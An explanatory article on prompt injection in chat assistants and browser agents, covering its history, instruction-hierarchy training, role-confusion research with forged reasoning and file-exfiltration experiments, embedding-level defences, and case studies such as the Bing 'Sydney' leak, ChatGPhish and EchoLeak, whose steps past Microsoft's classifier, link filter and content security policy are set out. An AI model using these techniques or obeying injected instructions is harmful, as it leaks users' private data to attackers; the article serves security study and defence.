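# Prompt injection in chatbots and in browser agents

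## What prompt injection is, and what a browser agent adds to a chatbot

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software built on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It occurs whenever text makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page with a recipe for leek soup. As a joke, the cook has added a line asking any AI that reads the page to answer in rhyme. If the assistant replies with a poem, it has followed an instruction from the cook, who had no authority to give it one.

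Something much like this happened without an attack in June 2024, when a developer gave a demo chatbot the documentation for LLM, a tool by the programmer Simon Willison, and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. In *Prompt injection*, the running collection of his posts on the subject, Willison (2025) traced the answer to his own release notes, which included a sample command asking a model to play a gerbil. The demo searched the documentation for the passages closest to the question and added them to the prompt. The passage with the gerbil example was the closest match, and the model took on the role.

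Prompt injection is possible in both chatbots and browser agents because of how an application assembles a model's input. For each answer, the application combines the developer's system prompt, which sets out the assistant's purpose and limits, with the user's message, the earlier conversation, and anything the application has fetched, such as a web page, an email or search results. Markers called role tags show whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Model developers also train their models on an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text, and tool output, such as a fetched page, is to be used as information and never followed as instructions. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stray sentence, but instructions and fetched content still arrive in the same input, and the model has to rely on learned habit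 to tell them apart.

A plain chatbot outputs an answer for a person to read, so the leek poem only appears on the screen. A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Software called a harness feeds pages to the model and turns its decisions into browser operations. The harness gives the model the user's task and the current page, the model outputs a next step, such as clicking a certain button, and the harness performs it. The harness then gives the model the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask the user something. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) describes Google's version for Chrome, called auto browse, which opens a new tab with a special badge and scrolls, clicks and enters text there while a side panel shows each step.

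In such a loop, the cook's sentence can affect the next click, and no person may read anything before that click happens. A task can also cover many pages that the user never chose or looks at, so more strangers can put text into the model's input. The line between chatbot and agent is blurry, since many chat assistants run searches or read a user's mail. The important difference is how much the software can do with the model's output before a human sees it.

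### The name and its history

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published a series of experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a text from English into French, but the text was itself an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and an instruction to translate it regardless. On 12 September, a day after the first of these examples, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for the problem, after an old flaw in database software.

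Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a carelessly written program builds a command by inserting text a visitor typed, such as a user name, the database will run any SQL in that text. An attacker can then delete a whole table by filling in a form. Developers who built products on GPT-3 were combining text in the same way, putting the customer's text after a fixed instruction. Parameterized queries reliably prevent the problem in SQL by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison wanted the same separation in GPT-3, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current language models.

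That same week, a recruitment startup became one of the first public victims when it released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got the bot to repeat its instructions and post threats against the president.

Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the name before him. The user wrote of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022 and also drew the comparison with SQL. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May.

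In all these cases, the person who wanted the model to misbehave was also the person typing to it. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks from outside the chat and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, the attacker puts instructions in material that the victim's assistant is likely to fetch.

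They tried this on their own applications, built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading the open page, handling email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. The tools served prepared content, so the tests touched no real accounts. They also tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a public product that ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could sit in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open. The researchers wrote instructions into HTML comments, parts of a page's source that a browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them. In most cases the model kept following an injected instruction for the rest of the conversation.

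Greshake and colleagues classified the attacks by delivery method and by result. An attacker can publish the text where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The attacker can also disguise it, for instance by hiding it in an image or by using a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The results they list include fraud, the spread of malware, falsified summaries, disruption of the service, and the theft of private data, which is called exfiltration when the data is sent to the attacker. Much later work uses the same classification.

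The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible in early 2023 but gave little idea of how often they would work. An attempt on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot lost much of its effect once the injected text was part of a larger application. Researchers now compare systems by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. This rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attack, which the attacker repeatedly revises to beat a particular defence, is a much harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

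### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is often confused with the two kinds of injection. It means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse.

| | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | Which rule the text breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | Mostly the developer, whose product misbehaves or gives away its instructions | The developer's rules for the application |
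| Indirect injection | A third party, in a page, email or file | Mostly the user | The rule that fetched content never commands |
| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | The model's maker, or outsiders if the answer helps someone hurt them | The limits that the maker trained into the model |

Willison argued in March 2024 for a strict distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. He defined injection as requiring trusted and untrusted text to be joined in one prompt. He wrote that a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection can do any harm the application has the power to do. His practical argument is stronger. A filter trained on jailbreaks will stop a request for a napalm recipe, but it may well pass an email that asks the recipient's assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them, because the request is ordinary except that it comes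 from the email's sender instead of the user.

Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking this way. Greshake and colleagues count circumventing content restrictions as a form of prompt injection. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, OWASP, a software security organisation, also groups the two together in its 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of injection, until a conversation on X persuaded him that they were distinct problems.

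The disagreement is partly about terminology, but prompt injection and jailbreaking do overlap. Developers often write safety rules into the system prompt, as OpenAI did with the limits on image requests in ChatGPT, so a user who persuades the model to ignore such a rule has carried out both an injection and a jailbreak. Jailbreak text can also be injected through a web page. In early 2023, a Bing Chat session ended when a user typed in a jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the model complied when similar text came from a web page.

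A user may also copy a paragraph from a website and paste it into a chatbot, unaware that the site's owner has inserted an instruction in the text. This is indirect injection even though the user pasted the instruction, because a third party wrote it and it could harm the user.

Indirect injection is the main worry for browser agents because the user is its likely victim. Security researchers have an older term for the agent's position, the "confused deputy", which means a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The harm depends on what authority the agent has, which on the web comes largely from cookies.

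### Cookies, sessions and origins

The basic protocol of the web does not link one page request to the next, so a website responds to a successful login by sending the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that is often a long random code. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site, which the site then treats as the user's. This is called an authenticated session. It lasts until the user logs out or the site lets it expire, which can take weeks.

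The browser doesn't send a password during a session, so anything that can make it send requests can act as the user. Someone who copies the session cookie can often do the same from another computer. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in 2026, it told administrators in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to remind people that cookie and session files are sensitive data.

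A browser may be logged in to a bank, a mail provider and an employer at the same time, so it keeps sites apart by origin. An origin is the combination of scheme (the "https" at the front of an address), host name and port (a number that is usually hidden). Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read another origin's data, so code on the soup page cannot read the mail in the next tab. The policy does not restrict an agent that reads both tabs on the user's behalf, because the agent is not a script from either site.

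Login sessions are stored in a particular browser, so which accounts an agent can reach depends a good deal on which browser it operates. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that people already signed in to a website in Chrome may have to sign in again in the app's built-in browser.

### The products on offer in late 2026

The simplest product is the page summariser, which reads the open page and answers questions about it but takes no actions. Products that do only this are becoming hard to find. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced in August that Google's assistant would summarise pages for all Android users in the United States, and that AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could also have it act on pages through auto browse.

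Chrome has thus joined the browsers with a built-in agent. ChatGPT Atlas, the best-known browser designed with an agent from the start, stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI had presented it in October 2025 in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents* (2026), a buyers' comparison from November, lists Perplexity's Comet as free and Opera Neon at $19.90 a month, along with an agent in Microsoft's Edge that was still rolling out to some American subscribers. A browser agent can also work on sites where the user isn't already signed in. Google's *The new era of browsing* explains that, with the user's permission, auto browse can sign in to sites through Google's password manager.

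Other companies add the agent to an existing browser as an extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* marks the end of that product's pilot phase and warns that attackers may hide instructions in a page, an email or even a form field. OpenAI took the same approach after Atlas. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) reported in October that the ChatGPT extension could now read open tabs, fill in forms and send messages. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported that the extension can do this on sites where the user is already signed in, including Gmail and Salesforce, if it has the permissions, and put its users at about seven million.

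The same two companies also offer agents that work in a separate, built-in browser. In *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, Anthropic promises that the user's tabs and logins stay out of it. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide for users of its coding agent, recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the extension for sites that need a login. Atlas had offered a similar choice within one product, with a "logged out mode" in which the agent worked without the user's credentials. The separation lasts only as long as the user maintains it, because a built-in browser starts without the logins from Chrome but gains one each time the user signs in to a site there.

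## Why a language model takes data for instructions

### How separate messages become one sequence

A chat window shows a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives it as one long list of numbers. OpenAI documents the exact format for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, so we can follow the leek soup page into a model step by step.

The application starts with a system message that gives the model's name, the current date and the built-in tools. Next comes a developer message, which holds what most people call the system prompt, and then the user's request to summarize the page. The application puts a marker, the name of the role and a second marker before the content of each message, and a third marker after it. The markers and the role name together form the role tag. Software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words,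 and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The markers have numbers too, and in gpt-oss the one that opens a message is 200006.

The application starts a message for the model at the end of the list, and the model continues it one token at a time. To read the recipe, the model writes a request for the browsing tool and ends it with a special marker. When the marker appears, the software stops the model and runs the tool to fetch the page. It adds the page's text to the list as another message, labeled with the tool's name instead of a role, and starts a new message for the model to continue. The list now holds the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's notes and the whole recipe, including the cook's line about rhyming, separated only by a few markers.

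OpenAI (2024), in a document on how its models should behave, specified that the application always sets the role, so neither the model nor the cook chooses the tag on the recipe. As long as the application labels its messages correctly, the tag is good evidence of where a text came from, but its effect depends on what the model does with it.

The model first looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each token. In an ordinary model the embedding depends only on the token, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues explain in *ASIDE* (2025), so the word "answer" starts with the same embedding in the user's request and in the cook's line. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens, including the role tag. The model can learn from this that one "answer" came from the user and the other from a web page, but nothing in its design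 forces it to treat them differently.

### How models learn the instruction hierarchy

The documentation for gpt-oss ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A model follows such a ranking only if it has been trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow one.

Some of their training examples contained lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread them over different roles. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the undivided request. In other examples, the lower-ranked instructions contradicted the higher-ranked ones or had nothing to do with them. The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen these lower-ranked instructions,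 or to refuse if it could not proceed.

For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues trained a separate model to insert instructions into search results, and rewarded it when an insertion diverted the assistant from its task. They then trained the assistant to answer as though the insertion were absent. This approach treats every instruction on a website as one to ignore. Yet they also give an example of web text that a model should follow, a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score. A chatbot can do its job without following such text, but a browser agent can complete few tasks if it never acts on a button marked "continue". It has to follow the page's directions for doing the task while ignoring any attempt to change the task, and both arrive under the same role tag.

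Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state a newer OpenAI version of the hierarchy as a formal rule with four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of answers that the instructions from role *i* allow. Going down the ranking from the top, the model should compute

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

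Suppose the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French. The model can follow both instructions by answering in French without the PIN. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, no answer satisfies all three, and the model should disregard the page's instruction. The cook's line is a harder case because a rhyming summary is still a summary, so the line doesn't conflict with the user's request. Taken literally, the rule allows the model to follow it, even though Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted. The same is true of any instruction that adds something to the user's task without contradicting it.

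To train the rule into GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks that each have a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message and a short program that checks the answer. An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the gap. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earns a reward when its answer passes the check. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", so that a failure reflects a wrong priority and not a lack of skill. In some tasks the request only looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

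After the training, human testers who repeatedly revised their attacks had a success rate of 11.7%, down from 36.2% against the original model. But when the researchers then trained an attacker model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

Models also learn some respect for roles without being taught it directly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that modern training data include many logged conversations, in which the model nearly always follows the system message. This creates a strong habit of following it, but the habit can fail. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues on which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

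### Why there is no parameterized query for a language model

Databases avoid this uncertainty with parameterized queries, which send the command before the data. The command has an empty slot for a value such as a customer's name, and the database determines which table to search and which operation to perform before it receives the name. If the name is itself a valid SQL command, the database still only searches for a customer with that name.

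A tool message looks a little like such a slot, but the model has no earlier stage at which it fixes what the instructions are. It infers what the developer wants, what the user wants and what the recipe contains by the same process, from the same list of tokens, so a sentence in the recipe can change the outcome.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning against comparing the two flaws. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it after noticing that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the flaws were alike. He feared that they would expect a similar fix.

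He grants that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike at first. A recruiter might ask a model to score a CV, and the candidate might hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The data would then act as an instruction, just as in SQL injection. But a database processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can fix the underlying problem by enforcing that difference. The same is true of several other classic flaws, and some ARM processors even tag areas of memory with their purpose. A language model, he argues, only ever predicts the "next token" from the text so far. Detecting attacks, training the model to rank instructions and marking text as data all try to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it.

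He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage a deceived model can do. He thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also sees a parallel with the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves.

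The argument is convincing about guarantees, since no one can point to a step at which a language model becomes unable to read data as a command. It is less informative about how well a model might learn the distinction in practice. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offers a way to measure this. It treats a model as a function with one input for instructions and another for data, places a stray task in each input in turn, and compares the outputs. A model that joined the two inputs would give the same outputs and score zero. Real models should fall between that and perfect separation. Researchers have looked at what happens to role tags inside models to find out why they fall short.

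### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML, 2026) argues that language models identify the speaker mainly by how a text sounds. A model can then give a sentence on a web page the same authority as a user's request because it sounds like one, whatever its role tag.

Ye and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. In real conversations, user text has a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognize either the tag or the style. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the tag for the model's own reasoning. Because the words were the same under every tag and the researchers also controlled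 for the text's position, the probe could learn only what the tag does to the vectors.

For a token *t* with internal vector *h*ₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ).

"Toolness" is the same measure for tool output, and "CoTness" for the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, which it writes before its answer.

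The researchers first tested the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters. With correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. Without any tags, it was 83%. When the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags, it was still 85%, with only 2% Userness. The probes had never seen a conversation in training, yet the style of the text alone produced the internal pattern that they had learned from tags.

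In an experiment closer to what a browser agent faces, Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags and measured Userness in four models.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
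| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Putting user-style text inside tool tags only slightly lowers its Userness, the degree to which the model internally represents it as user text (middle column). If the tags determined how the model represents the text, Userness would be close to zero. The tags had even less effect on assistant-style text.

Position matters for system text in a similar way. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of a sequence looked internally like system text. When the researchers inserted a genuine system message 100 tokens in, it scored only 5% for the system role.

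Ye and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict what an agent does. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarize and a folder containing a file of simulated passwords. Each page contained a command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers kept the wording of the command the same but placed it in 212 different frames. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some imitated the message formats of various chat models, and some gave no hint of a role. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest. The researchers measured Userness on the command alone, so the scores reflect how the surrounding text changed the model's processing of the same words.

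The frames that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness might therefore merely reflect which frames make good attacks. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed. A ten-percentage-point increase in Userness still multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8.

### The same forgery in a chat and in an agent

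Two experiments in the paper also bear directly on whether chatbots and agents have the same weakness. Both use an attack that Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, in which outside text imitates the reasoning a model writes for itself. Models normally act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so a successful imitation could influence them more than a user's request would.

In the chat experiment, the researchers sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17–52% for the three GPT-5 series models. The researchers tested the plain requests themselves, but the standard jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's own reports on the models, so the jailbreak figures are a less exact baseline.

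In the agent experiment, an agent with command-line access had to summarize a web page. The page contained a fake user command telling the agent to send out a file of secrets. That command alone worked 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised the success rate to 56–70% across all the models.

The success rates from the two experiments don't show which setting is safer, because they measure different things. In the chat, an attack succeeded if the model broke its maker's limits and gave harmful information to the person who asked for it. In the agent task, it succeeded if the agent tried to send the user's file to a stranger, whether or not the file arrived. Within each experiment, forged reasoning greatly increased the success rate, whether it arrived in a user's message or in a web page. This is good evidence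 that both settings share the same flaw, although the agent had no browser and no logged-in accounts.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues believe it does, and their best evidence comes from changing the style of the forgeries. They had another model rewrite each one, keeping its argument but removing the features that made it sound like the target model's reasoning. In the chat experiment, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages' average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%, and the probes classed most of the text as user input. Milder rewrites, also tested on gpt-oss-20b, had success rates between 26% and 58%, and a rewrite that lowered CoTness more never had a higher success rate than one that lowered it less.

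This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the 1,000 attempts, because the researchers changed the style themselves and saw the effect. The rewrite might also have weakened the argument, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because a further test showed that the argument's plausibility evidently made little difference. Forgeries that gave plainly absurd reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible ones.

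So style does affect whether the attack works. It is less certain that style does this by changing the internal sense of role that the probes measure. A rewrite could reduce CoTness and the attack's success through separate mechanisms. A more direct test would keep the text the same, shift the model's internal vectors along the direction that marks a role, and see whether obedience changes. Ye and colleagues report no such experiment.

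The choice of models also limits the result. A probe needs access to a model's internal vectors, so the researchers could use it only on the four open models in the table, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and not on the GPT-5 series, which they also attacked. All 1,000 exfiltration attempts used gpt-oss-20b, the only model that often followed standard injections. The rise from 2% to 70% may be quite different in a model that resists them better.

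Userness falls by about 12 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b when user text gets a tool tag, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model. Rewritten forgeries in a user message mostly registered as user text, so the tag seems to matter more when the style gives no strong signal. Ye and colleagues say standard injections often failed against the other models because those models had memorized attack patterns, which would explain why new attacks keep getting through. A modest effect from the tag could also be part of the reason standard injections failed, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

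Two outside researchers, Gupta and Tembey of the security vendor Operant AI, have since tried role probes on two other models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), they compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

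| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention measure | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe scored successful attacks higher than failed ones, as the theory of role confusion predicts, though on Gemma the gap was small. A measure of attention, which tracks how far the model's processing shifts away from the original instruction just before it answers, did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that such a signal more closely reflects the attacker's influence on the answer. Their test is only a partial replication, because they measured resemblance to system text instead of user text and put the attacks inside the user's message, where the attacks did not have to overcome a tool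 tag.

They also cite a finding that fits less well with a theory based on perception. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which an agent built on Qwen3-8B had met an injection and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. Recognizing a risk is different from knowing which role a text belongs to, but the finding suggests that some injections succeed after the model has noticed something wrong.

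### Building the separation into the model

If the problem starts with identical embeddings for instructions and data, one remedy is to make the embeddings different, as Zverev and colleagues did with a method called ASIDE. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding. If the same token appears in data, the model splits its embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn. The application decides which tokens count as data, so imitating a role tag does not exempt a web page's text from the rotation.

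The researchers applied the rotation to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and then trained them on ordinary examples of instructions and answers, without any attacks. For comparison, they trained unmodified versions on the same examples, with markers and a prompt to show which text was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12 and 44 percentage points, mostly with little change in the quality of the answers. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of injections in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. An earlier design that adds a learned offset to each embedding brought almost no improvement on these benchmarks, and the separation it created at the start faded in later layers.

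Zverev and colleagues also trained probes on the unmodified models, and after several layers these could reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. An ordinary model therefore contains information about the difference, which appears to contradict Ye and colleagues. But the model does not necessarily rely on that information when the style of a text conflicts with it, which is the case Ye and colleagues tested.

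Other results from the same models support the role-confusion account. Zverev and colleagues looked for an internal pattern that normally appears when a model reads an instruction. In an unmodified model, the pattern appeared on 12% of data tokens overall but on 39% of the tokens in instructions placed among the data. With ASIDE, those figures fell to 5% and 15%.

They also ran an experiment similar to the one missing from the role-confusion study. They took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the injected words the embeddings for instructions instead of data, without changing the words. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. This shows that an internal mark for data can cause a model to resist an injection, at least if it was trained with that mark from the first layer on.

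The rotation makes data easier for a model to recognize but cannot prevent the model from obeying it, so David C's doubts about a complete fix still apply. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which all the instructions came from one place and all the data from another. A browser agent would have to apply the same rotation to a "continue" button and to an attacker's sentence on the same page.

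## What an injection can do inside a chat assistant

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, so the damage depends largely on what the application lets the model read and do. One chat assistant may have access only to the current conversation, while another may also fetch web pages, search the user's mail and remember things from week to week. Each added capability gives an attacker more data to steal or a new way to steal it.

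### Leaked system prompts

In February 2023, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu told Bing Chat to disregard its instructions and then asked what they were. It printed the rules Microsoft had written for it. They included the code name Sydney and a rule against revealing it, according to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same rules by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft confirmed in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that the rules were genuine and said they were part of a list of controls that it kept adjusting. Liu's wording stopped working after a day, but MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* reported that he soon found another that worked.

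This was a direct injection, in which the attacker was the user. The attacker wanted only the text on the screen, so nobody else had to act on the output. The harm fell on Microsoft and was little more than embarrassment. Users can break a developer's other rules in the same way, as strangers did with the remote-work bot on Twitter.

Such leaks are still common. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that on each platform it covered, over 80% of applications leaked content from their system prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had a developer instruction not to reveal the prompt. Such instructions clearly fail often, though only a comparison with the applications that didn't leak could show whether they help at all. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues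 that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, to be vulnerable.

These figures include many leaked prompts that contain nothing worth stealing. A leak does more damage when the developer has put a secret in the prompt. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the developer's access key for Amap, a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service on the developer's account.

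### False answers from fetched pages

Once an assistant reads web pages, anyone who publishes one can be the attacker, and the likely victim is the assistant's user. Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso demonstrated this in 2026 with an attack he called ChatGPhish. He put instructions in a web page and asked ChatGPT to summarize it. ChatGPT gave an ordinary summary, followed by a warning that a new device had signed in to the user's account and a link for checking the sign-in. The warning looked like OpenAI's own, but the link led to a site under the attacker's control.

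The attack relies on Markdown, a notation for formatting text. ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, which the chat window displays as headings, clickable links and images, including links and images from the fetched page. The Russian security magazine Xakep reported in *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026) that Ahmeti worried more about the attacker's content appearing inside an interface that people trust than about the injection itself.

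The attacker gets a password only if the user follows the link and types it in. But the browser loads images automatically, which reveals the user's IP address and browser type without a click. The fake warning can also include a QR code. Infobae's *Descubren ChatGPhish* (2026) points out that scanning it with a phone bypasses some of the security filters on an office computer.

Ahmeti reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2026. According to Xakep, OpenAI first replied that it could not reproduce the behaviour and then marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one. OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Xakep published its article on 1 June.

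### How a link or an image carries data out

When a browser requests a web address, it sends the part after the site's name to the site's server, which usually logs it. If an injection makes an assistant put a secret into the address of a link, clicking the link delivers the secret to whoever runs the server. An image works better for the attacker because the browser requests its address without a click.

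Microsoft (2025), in an account of its defences, says the known ways for an injection to steal data include links, images, tools that can write to a public place, and covert channels. For example, if an attacker can see whether an assistant used a certain tool, the injection can leak one bit by having the assistant either use that tool or not.

A serious theft also requires the assistant to have access to valuable data. In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that the attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw in July. Within a year of the discovery, another team found a way to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking a link.

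### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching the mail, files and Teams chats they can access and adding what it finds to the model's input. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email the employees whose mail it searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, used one email to steal data from Copilot.

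The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injections. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier did not detect the injection.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email when answering an ordinary question, as the demo chatbot had retrieved Willison's gerbil example. The researchers didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so they wrote a long email with many sections. Each section repeated the instructions under a heading on something employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

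At this point, the attacker's text and the company's documents were in the same input. The attacker instructed the model to put the most sensitive information it had in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally deletes links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognized only the usual Markdown notation. It did not delete links written in Markdown's other form, which puts a label in the text and the address further down. It also left in images written that way, so the user did not have to click anything.

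The last obstacle was the page's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The list included many of Microsoft's domains but not the attacker's. The researchers found a SharePoint address that would fetch content from any address, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams server forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

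The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of the case, says the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files or emails Copilot had fetched. Ravia believes that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June.

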